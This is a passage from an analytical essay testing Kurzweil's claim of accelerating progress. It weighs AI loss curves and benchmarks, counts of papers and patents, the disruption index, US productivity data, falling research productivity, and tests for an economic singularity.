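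The loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but the floor's value is unknown. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the remaining error if the floor were 0.6, but only an eighth if it were zero. Wherever the floor lies, a steady fall of 0.156 a year removes a growing percentage of the remaining error each year, but we can't calculate that percentage without knowing the floor.

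Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also declines over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

That omission changes the history considerably. Zvi observes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The acceleration appears at a different date in benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based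 on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

### From one measure to technology as a whole

Developers improve what they measure, so a benchmark can rise faster than the usefulness it is meant to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on this from the company's own laboratory. The estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The October rate varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

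Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that the length of task AI can reliably complete in real work is growing far more slowly than benchmark trends imply. Real tasks are messier than those a computer can mark automatically. The comparison covers only June to October 2026, which is too short to establish a growth rate, but it is hard to dispute that AI does worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

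Even with perfect measurements of every device, an estimate of how fast technology as a whole advances depends on how the measurements are combined. Suppose there are ten technologies. One improves by 42 percent a year, like integrated circuits, and nine improve by 5 percent. The median rate is 5 percent and the average rate is 8.7 percent. But if an analyst sets each technology's performance at 1 today and averages the performance levels after forty years, the average will have grown by 34 percent a year, almost entirely because of the one fast technology. Kurzweil's charts come close to the third method, since they concentrate on the technologies that improve fastest.

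The weights should reflect how much people rely on each technology. People rely heavily on some that improve slowly, such as concrete and passenger aircraft, and better chips do not make concrete set faster or shorten transatlantic flights.

Cost curves can also understate progress. A curve needs a product that exists throughout the period and keeps the same function, so it misses products that have no predecessor. The first MRI scanner let doctors see soft tissue in a way that had not been possible at any price, but it would appear on a chart only as the start of a new line. If more such products appeared each decade, technology could be accelerating while every existing curve held steady. Detecting this would require counting new products.

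## Counts of papers, patents and researchers

Nobody keeps a complete list of new products, but historians, librarians and patent offices have counted journals, papers, researchers and inventions. Most numbers people quote to support the recency claim come from these counts. The counts have grown for more than three centuries, but it is much less clear that the number of important discoveries has grown with them.

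### Price's law of growth

Price made this kind of counting a field of research. In books published in 1961 and 1963, he counted the scientific journals founded since 1665, including the many that had since closed. His total reached about 10 by the middle of the eighteenth century, 100 by 1800, 1,000 by 1850 and 10,000 by 1900. This tenfold rise every fifty years is equivalent to a doubling every 15 years.

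Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, reported that the numbers of scientific papers and scientists had also doubled every 10 to 15 years, a nearly millionfold rise since Newton's time. He attributed this growth to old science generating new science. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper cites about 12 others. So every 12 existing papers lead to one new paper a year, and the literature grows by about 8 percent a year.

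Price described the same kind of feedback as Kurzweil later did, and both arguments have the same weakness. Price's figures show that new papers cite old ones at a steady rate, but scientists still have to write the new papers. If the number of scientists had stopped growing in 1800, the old papers alone could not have sustained the 8 percent growth.

The 1963 book also contains the line that "80 to 90 percent" of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. With a doubling time of 15 years and a working life of 45, the recency formula gives 87.5 percent. The saying spread so widely that new readers may think Price was quoting somebody else, according to the foreword of the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*.

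Price did not expect the growth to last. In 1965, two years after warning of a "scientific doomsday", he wrote that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. On an S-curve, the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" in those countries 30 to 45 years after 1950. He thought developing countries could keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

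### Three and a half centuries of papers

Later researchers had far better data. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a database of selected journals. The number published each year grew by about 3 percent annually, doubling roughly every 24 years. To look further back, they sorted the 756 million references in those publications by the year of the cited work. The number of cited works from each year grew by less than 1 percent annually until about 1750, by 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9 percent after that.

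A growth rate that triples twice is weaker evidence for Kurzweil than it seems, because scientists cite old papers less than new ones, and this inflates the rate. If the number of papers rises 4 percent a year and the chance that a modern author cites a paper falls 4 percent with each year of its age, the number of references to each year's papers will appear to grow by about 8 percent a year. Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge that this effect makes the reference-based rate too high.

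In a paper with the same main title, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) counted publications instead of references. They combined four databases, one going back to 1665, and measured the cumulative total for each year.

| Period | Growth of the total per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to about 1810 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| About 1810 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
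| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |
| Whole period, single curve | 4.10% | 17.3 years |

The doubling time for the whole period is almost exactly Hamming's 17 years. The growth rate has gone up and down without a lasting rise, and it was higher during the Industrial Revolution than it has been since 1952. So the paper counts support exponential but not double exponential growth. At the post-war rate, 86 percent of all papers would date from the last forty years.

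The early figures are uncertain. Bornmann and colleagues found growth of almost 23 percent a year in the technical sciences between 1793 and 1810 but could not explain it. Three of their four databases start in 1800 or later, so the researchers had to estimate the missing years statistically.

A running total can also hide a slowdown. If yearly output of papers had grown by 5 percent a year for a long time and then stopped growing, the total would still be growing by nearly 3 percent a year fourteen years later. The 3 percent growth in yearly output that Bornmann and Mutz measured after 1980 may therefore be an early sign of slower growth, or it may reflect which journals the Web of Science included.

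The number of scientific publications worldwide did not level off when Price predicted. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found that it was still growing exponentially. Price's point about developing countries has proved more accurate. By 2022, authors in China wrote 27 percent of the world's science and engineering articles and authors in the United States 14 percent, according to the US National Science Board.

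### Are 90 percent of scientists alive today?

According to UNESCO's 2021 science report, the world had almost 8.9 million researchers in 2018, counting two half-time researchers as one. The number had grown 13.7 percent in four years, or about 3.3 percent a year. At that rate it would double every 21.6 years.

If scientists live for 55 years after starting work, as Hamming assumed, and their number had always doubled every 21.6 years, 83 percent of all scientists who ever lived would be alive today. With the 18-year doubling time reported by the Future of Life Institute, the share would be 88 percent. Since growth was faster in the past than it is now, the true share is probably between the two. Price's range of 80 to 90 percent still holds, and the popular figure of 90 percent is slightly too high.

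A weaker version of the saying, that more than half of all scientists who have ever lived are alive, would stay true even if growth in their number slowed greatly. If scientists live for 55 years after starting work, it holds as long as their number doubles in less than 55 years, which takes steady growth of only about 1.3 percent a year.

The number of scientists also explains most of the growth in papers. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who published their first papers between 1900 and 1998. The average scientist's name appeared on more papers over time, but each paper also had more authors. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the credit among co-authors, they found that output per scientist had not risen in a century. Counting papers is therefore close to counting the people who write them, which measures effort.

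### The knowledge doubling curve

The most dramatic figures come from the "knowledge doubling curve", which people credit to the American architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller. In the usual version, given in Industry Tap's *Knowledge Doubling Curve*, human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. It says knowledge now doubles every 13 months and, according to IBM, will soon double every 12 hours.

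Fuller's "Pure Science Acceleration Chart" in *Critical Path* (1981) shows when scientists isolated the chemical elements. This is a real count, but chemists already knew more than 80 of the 92 elements up to uranium by 1900, so the number could not have doubled again in the twentieth century, let alone every 25 years.

A second series that people often attribute to Fuller is by someone else. It sets all knowledge in AD 1 at one unit, which doubles by 1500 and again by 1750, 1900, 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), a post on the blog Overweening Generalist, traces the series to a 1973 study by the economist Georges Anderla for the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich industrial countries. A 1979 book by Alvin Silverstein popularised it, and the novelist Robert Anton Wilson renamed the unit a "Jesus".

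The early values in the series cannot be counts of papers, because the first scientific journals appeared in 1665. Knowledge grows eightfold in the series between 1950 and 1973, while at the post-war rate that Bornmann and colleagues found, the total number of papers grew about threefold.

The 12-hour figure probably comes from IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a brochure promoting the company's data-management services. It reported, without giving a source, a projection that within four years "the world's information base" would be doubling every 11 hours. The passage is about stored digital data. A blog post by Dikian (2011), *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours*, referred to knowledge instead of data in its title. The Industry Tap version changed 11 hours to 12 and linked the forecast to the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet).

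The forecast was also wrong about data. A study sponsored by the storage company EMC (2011) found that the world's information was more than doubling every two years, which is about 1,600 times as long as 11 hours. It estimated that people would create and copy 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 trillion gigabytes) in 2011. If that amount had doubled every 11 hours, within three months it would have had more bits than the observable universe has atoms.

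Industry Tap gives no source for its claim that knowledge doubles every 13 months. Although people have measured the isolation of elements, the number of papers and the volume of data, nobody has measured how quickly knowledge doubles. EMC's figure for the volume of data includes copies, so sending a film to a thousand people adds a thousand films to the total.

### Why more papers need not mean more progress

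Saurabh Bagchi, a computer scientist at Purdue University, argues in a post for Communications of the ACM that innovation has sped up because the numbers of patents, publications and journals have all risen for fifty years. This common argument holds only if each new paper is worth about as much as an old one. Researchers can split one result into several papers, and a proof of a famous conjecture counts as one paper, as does a minor correction.

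arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That is seven times as fast as the post-war growth of the literature. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in response to AI. AI has also contributed to real discoveries in the same period, but the number of submissions doesn't measure how much of the increase consists of them.

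Price himself doubted that head-counts measure the size of science. He noticed that going from a first paper to a second seemed about as hard for an author as going from the 10th to the 20th or the 100th to the 200th. He therefore proposed the logarithm of the number as a better measure. On that scale, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 papers are equally spaced, and three centuries of exponential growth appear as linear growth.

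He also found that about half of all papers come from a small core of authors, whose number is roughly the square root of the total. Among a million scientists, the core is a thousand people, and he guessed that they produce 70 to 80 percent of the important work. When the number of scientists quadruples, the core only doubles. If their number doubles every 15 years, the core therefore takes about 30 years to double. By this rule of thumb, important work could grow exponentially at half the rate of the total.

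### Patents and their categories

American patents give a longer record of technology itself. The US patent office has numbered them in one sequence since 1836, so readers can work out from the numbers how long each doubling of the total took.

| Patent number | Year issued | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1881 | |
| 500,000 | 1893 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1911 | 18 |
| 2,000,000 | 1935 | 24 |
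| 4,000,000 | 1976 | 41 |
| 8,000,000 | 2011 | 35 |

The total number of patents has looked roughly exponential since 1860, as Bellina and colleagues found, but it took about three times as long to double around 2000 as in the 1880s. A steady exponential would double at equal intervals. The yearly number of patents barely changed for much of the twentieth century. The US patent office granted about 44,000 in 1916, 62,000 in 1980 and 354,000 in 2019. The rise after 1980 is partly due to a legal change, since Congress set up a special appeals court in 1982 that upheld patents more often.

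The number of categories into which examiners sort patents grew even more slowly, in a nearly straight line until 1980. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), by Hyejin Youn and colleagues, covers American patents from 1790 to 2010 and treats each patent as a combination of these categories. The share of patents that introduced a new combination stayed constant, but the rate at which new categories appeared slowed markedly.

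A slow rise in the number of patent classification codes could mean that few new capabilities appeared, which would fit the view that most new technology rearranges existing technology. But it could also mean that examiners fitted new capabilities into old categories, since they can divide a crowded category or leave it alone.

### The disruption index

Several researchers have tried to count only the work that matters. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to separate work that replaces earlier work from work that builds on it. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the sources it used. Their index is

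disruption = (A − B)/(A + B + C)

The index is (A − B)/(A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The 1953 paper by James Watson and Francis Crick on the structure of DNA has an index of 0.62.

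Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. The average for physical science papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010, and the average for computing and communications patents fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same, so the average fell because the number of other works grew. At a constant number per year, the total of highly disruptive works grows linearly, and most of them would no longer be recent.

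In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and four colleagues argued that the fall came from database entries with no recorded references, which were more common among older papers. If the paper in the example lost its reference list, the eight papers that cite it would all count under A and the other two would drop out, raising its score from 0.4 to 1. If 40 of every 100 papers lacked references in an early year and 5 in a later one, and every other paper scored zero, the average would fall from 0.40 to 0.05 with no change in science.

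Holst and colleagues found that a plotting error had left these perfect scores out of the published charts, although the averages included them. The documents with these scores usually did contain references, but the data listed none. When Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random and kept the entries without references, the decline still appeared.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains when they exclude the entries without references. They also pointed out that their critics' regression, designed to correct for those entries, shows a decline, and that the critics' dataset had nearly three times as many such entries as the original.

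With millions of papers, even a tiny decline is statistically significant, so the size of the remaining decline matters more. That size depends on another correction, because reference lists have grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources. If the number of papers citing only the references in the example rises from 2 to 20, the index falls from 0.4 to 0.14, though the paper is no less original. Alexander Petersen and colleagues make this objection in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation*. The steep fall in the 2023 charts is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, and it is still unclear whether a smaller one exists.

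### Huebner's falling rate of innovation

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, argued in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. By 2005 the rate had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

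The decline in Huebner's data depends on dividing the number of innovations by world population. Seven innovations per billion people per year is about 4 a year for the population of 1600 and about 45 for that of 2005, so the yearly total grew more than tenfold. The total is the better measure of how fast technology changes. The rate per person is closer to a measure of research productivity, but even for that purpose world population is a poor measure of effort, since much of its growth came in countries that did little research.

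Kurzweil fairly objected that the list of events was arbitrary, but the objection applies equally to his own milestone chart. The futurist John Smart argued that innovation increasingly happens inside machines and production systems, where the people who compile histories don't notice it. That is plausible for a car's electronics or a chip factory, but without a way to count the hidden innovations, the argument could be used to explain away any decline.

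Huebner's second piece of evidence was that American patents per head had peaked in the 1910s, but the rate has since passed that peak. In 1916 the patent office granted about 430 patents per million Americans, including patents to foreigners. In 2019 it granted about 510 per million to American residents alone. Patent law affects these numbers so much that the rise doesn't prove Americans became more inventive, but it removes this reason for thinking they had become less so.

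### Breakthrough patents come in waves

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy, judges American patents since 1840 by comparing their wording instead of counting citations, which are scarce in older records. An important patent should differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, because later inventors take up its ideas. In simplified form, a patent's score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones. A patent with a similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones scores 3, while one that resembles both equally scores 1.

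"Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run" classes the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs and counts them relative to population. The counts peaked in the 1880s, driven by electricity and transport, again in the 1920s and 1930s, driven by chemicals and electricity, and a third time after 1980, driven by computers and communications. These waves fit neither Huebner's single peak in 1873 nor a smooth acceleration. An engineer who started work in 1950 would have seen fewer breakthroughs per person in the first half of their career than in the second.

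Kelly and colleagues adjusted each score for the year of the patent, because language and the quality of the scanned text changed over time. The adjustment also removes any real improvement that all patents in a year had in common, so the waves are more reliable than any long-run trend across them. This limits what the method can show about Kurzweil's law. A patent also needs about ten years of successors before it can get a full score, so the method can't yet show whether the AI inventions of the 2020s belong to the wave that began after 1980 or to a larger one.

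## Economic growth and the return on research

Patent counts don't measure how much an invention is worth to the people who use it. Economic statistics weigh inventions through prices and cover every kind of technology. If technology as a whole is advancing faster, people should be getting more output from the same work and equipment.

Economists measure technology's contribution to growth with total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. If a country's output grows 3 percent in a year, and additional workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, total factor productivity grew 1 percent. Better technology is the main source of such growth over long periods, but better management and errors in the data also affect the figure.

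### American productivity since 1890

The economist Robert Gordon assembled a long series for the United States in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

| Period | Growth of total factor productivity per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% | 151 years |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |

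If Kurzweil's law applied to the whole economy, the growth rates would climb from row to row. If the yearly gain in productivity doubled every decade, as he says the overall rate of progress does, productivity would eventually grow about 7 percent a year. Actual growth never reached 2 percent a year over any of these periods, and it was slower in the latest one than in the age of steam. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used official figures as well as Gordon's and found the same inverted U. He puts the peak in the 1950s and the average for 2000 to 2014, a period that includes the end of the computer boom, at 1.0 percent.

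Gordon's explanation is that the inventions of the late nineteenth century were unusually important and that many of the changes they brought, such as the end of the outdoor toilet, can happen only once. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and the telephone changed how people ate, travelled, worked and stayed alive. He thinks computers have changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information handling. He regards the faster growth from 1996 to 2004 as a temporary effect of the internet and expects growth to return, at best, to the pace of the preceding two decades.

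The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case with production figures in *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating—Because You've Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*. American factories built 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923. Power companies generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926. These figures are a reminder that fast change is not new, but the productivity table is much stronger evidence, because anything that grows from near zero, including smartphones, grows quickly at first.

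It is evidence against a broad version of the law, including Kurzweil's claim of 20,000 years of progress, which could not be true in an economy with no productivity growth. His narrower claim, about the price and capacity of information technology, could still be true in such an economy.

### The cost of steady growth

Falling productivity growth would be less surprising if people had lost interest in research, but spending on it rose throughout. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the two directly. They define

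research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, rather than by counting researchers. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. If spending rises from $1 billion to $4 billion while earnings rise from $50,000 to $100,000, research effort rises from 20,000 researchers to 40,000. The measure gives less weight to less able researchers, because they earn less, and it includes spending on laboratory equipment.

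Moore's law is their main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Over that time the research effort of some 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold. So if a thousand researchers could double the transistor count in two years in 1971, it took 18,000 to do it in 2014. The 18-fold figure depends on whose research is counted. Other ways of adding up the whole industry's research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold, and counting Intel's alone gives 347-fold.

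The table gives a selection of results from Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper.

| Field | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none; it rose |
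| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in crops by the growth in yield per acre, which averaged about 1.5 percent a year for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and progress in drugs by the number of new approvals. For diseases, it estimates the years of life saved by falling death rates and measures research effort by the number of publications or clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Before that decline, cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

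The case studies could mislead if progress comes mainly from entirely new products, as it did when transistors replaced tubes. The last row includes new products because it compares growth in total factor productivity with national investment in research and other intellectual property. By those figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. A follow-up by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund (2020), mentioned on the blog Nintil, also found falling research productivity in China and Germany.

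The title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is broader than the paper's method supports. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate question. If the measure were transistors added per researcher, research productivity in chips would have risen more than 150,000-fold. The choice of unit matters far less for corn, whose yield only about doubled. The decline in research productivity may also have other causes, such as companies doing more research to defend their existing markets.

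### Rising effort and Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil could reply that his model already includes growing spending. Chips fit that model well. Bloom and colleagues think the research effort on chips grew so fast because demand for better chips did.

But in Kurzweil's equations, more resources raise the growth rate. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times the research effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014. They were still doubling about every two years, so the extra effort only kept growth steady.

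Bloom and colleagues estimate how quickly each percentage gain gets harder as a technology improves. Their estimates imply that the elasticity of new ideas with respect to existing ones is about 0.8 for chips and about −2.4 for the whole economy. Exponential growth at constant research effort requires an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.8 and research effort frozen at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold, and by then a doubling would have been taking eight years.

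The chip record fits exponential growth, but not the self-sustaining kind. The figure for chips is closer to one than that of any other field in the study, which may be why Kurzweil's argument looks so convincing to people in the computer industry. The negative figure for the economy means that, on balance, past advances have made new ones harder to make.

In *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, the historian Joel Mokyr (2013) disputes the idea that inventors are running out of easy discoveries. He argues that technology supplies better instruments for science, which then improves technology. Telescopes and microscopes made much of the scientific revolution possible, and X-ray crystallography did the same for the discovery of DNA's structure. He says technology builds "taller and taller ladders" to reach the higher fruit. This is the feedback Kurzweil describes, and it is surely real. But research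 spending includes the cost of these instruments, and up to 2014 discoveries became harder to make faster than the instruments became cheaper.

AI could change that by supplying researchers as well as instruments. The evidence so far is mixed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research doesn't contradict this, because AI adds to the research effort even if each unit of effort produces less.

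### Why cheaper computing need not raise growth

Even when a technology improves exponentially, its effect on the economy depends on how much people spend on it. Suppose productivity grows 40 percent a year in computing and 1 percent a year everywhere else. If computing makes up 5 percent of the economy, overall growth is about 3 percent. If its share falls to 1 percent, growth drops to 1.4 percent. With a share of 25 percent, growth is nearly 11 percent.

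The Australian economist John Quiggin argued against Kurzweil in his 2005 *Singularity draft review* that a thousandfold improvement in computers over twenty years could mean two very different things. Computers might do mostly what they do now at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they did with photography and music, and each activity would then improve at the speed of computing. He estimated that technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990, when communications became digital. Quiggin returned to the argument in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he thought it already covered the current debate about AI and growth.

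The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the price falls 10 percent and people buy 5 percent more, they spend less and computing's share of the economy shrinks. If they buy 20 percent more, its share grows. The share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

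He also suggested why it might stay near one. Many useful tasks may be like weather forecasting, where each further step in accuracy takes a large multiple of the computing power. If one more day of reliable forecast needs ten times the computing power, a thousandfold increase adds three days.

At the end of November, Quiggin (2026) applied the question to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, he thinks AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but have little effect on most others, and investors will lose most of what they have spent on data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but said nobody could be sure. Purchases of AI chips have grown far faster than their price has fallen, which looks like an elasticity well above one. But the buyers are investing in revenue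 they hope to earn later, so it is too early to answer his question from these purchases.

Nordhaus studied how American spending responded to falling prices since 1929, across 89 categories of consumption. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 points a year. But information technology's share rose in every period he examined. That agrees with Quiggin's guess, though the statistical evidence for it was weak.

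### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Demand for computing can raise economic growth no higher than the growth rate of computing itself, but Nordhaus showed that production has no such limit. If firms can easily substitute computers for workers, computers take a growing share of production, and because computers help make computers, growth keeps rising. He simulated an economy in which the number of workers stayed constant, capital became 10 percent more effective each year, and substitution was moderately easy (an elasticity of 1.25, where any value above one is enough for growth to keep rising). Growth looked ordinary for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose explosively, even as workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

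He turned the model into tests of whether such a process is under way. The table compares his results, based on data up to about 2014, with those of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which reports monthly on a revised set of indicators. The table uses its ratings from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
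| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out |
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear | Left out |
| Hidden gains appear outside the computer industry | No | Left out |

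Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that they would take about a century to reach the levels at which growth took off in his simulation. The 2021 published version kept the conclusion that the singularity is not near. The extrapolation is the weakest part of his work because it uses a steady trend to date a process whose main feature is acceleration, and his own simulation shows that ordinary growth today is compatible with an explosion later. His tests are still good evidence that no explosion had begun.

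Of the 12 indicators in Stanford's tracker, two gave strong evidence in July, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity were all neutral and had not departed from recent levels. The economist Phil Trammell wrote in an earlier version of the tracker that there was "little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in macroeconomic data.

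The two strong ratings are somewhat suspect. The tracker compares each indicator with its level around 2010, so a trend that started long before modern AI counts as evidence if it continues. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets are both such trends. On the other hand, productivity growth varies so much from year to year that this kind of test could easily miss an extra half a percentage point from AI.

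### Gains the statistics miss

Kurzweil has long argued that official figures leave out most of the benefit of information technology. National accounts record a phone at its price, although the computing power inside it would have cost a fortune a few decades earlier, and they barely record free services such as search. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, has made the same complaint about Silicon Valley's products.

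Official statistics do understate growth, but this explains a slowdown only if the error has grown. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, a fall in measured growth from 2 percent to 1 percent is a fall in true growth from 2.5 percent to 1.5 percent. Statisticians also missed a great deal in the past. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1915, compared with 20 in 1970, and national output includes hardly any of the value of that change.

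Two studies tested whether the measurement error had grown enough to explain the slowdown after 2004. Chad Syverson (2017) calculated that if labour productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the American economy would have produced at least $2.7 trillion more in 2015. The largest available estimate of the uncounted benefit from internet technologies was less than a third of that. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more information technology.

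David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) found that statisticians had understated improvements in computer hardware. But the United States made more of its own hardware before 2004, so correcting the error raises growth more in the earlier period and makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger. They treated free online services mostly as a gain in people's enjoyment of leisure, which was real but too small to offset the slowdown.

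If computers are better than the statistics show, the businesses that use them should be producing more than their measured inputs can explain. Nordhaus also looked for such unexplained gains in industries outside information technology and found no broad rise through 2014.

A ten-year doubling implies productivity growth of 7 percent a year. For measurement error to explain the gap between that and the measured 0.4 percent, statisticians would have to be missing more than 6 percentage points of growth every year. No study suggests an error near that size.

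### Late payoffs

A better defence is that major technologies take decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) gave the example of the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half by 1920. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the work. This agrees with Gordon's table, in which productivity grew slowly during electrification and quickly afterwards.

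The costs of such a reorganisation also distort the figures, because the statistics do not count what a company is building when it spends a year retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) estimated that counting this investment for computers and software would put American total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The adjustment adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004, but it also raises growth in earlier years, so the slowdown remains.

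The most plausible reason AI has not yet shown up in productivity is that its effects take time. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent much more reasonable, which would be about double the recent American rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent, but his company's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

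Delay is a much weaker defense of Kurzweil's law as a description of the past century. If every technology took forty years to affect growth, growth in the 2000s would reflect the technology of the 1960s, and growth in the 2010s that of the 1970s. With progress doubling every decade, growth should still have been rising all along, just forty years late. Delays could hide the acceleration only if they kept getting longer, and Kurzweil maintains that people are adopting new technologies faster than ever.

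## How old the technology in use is

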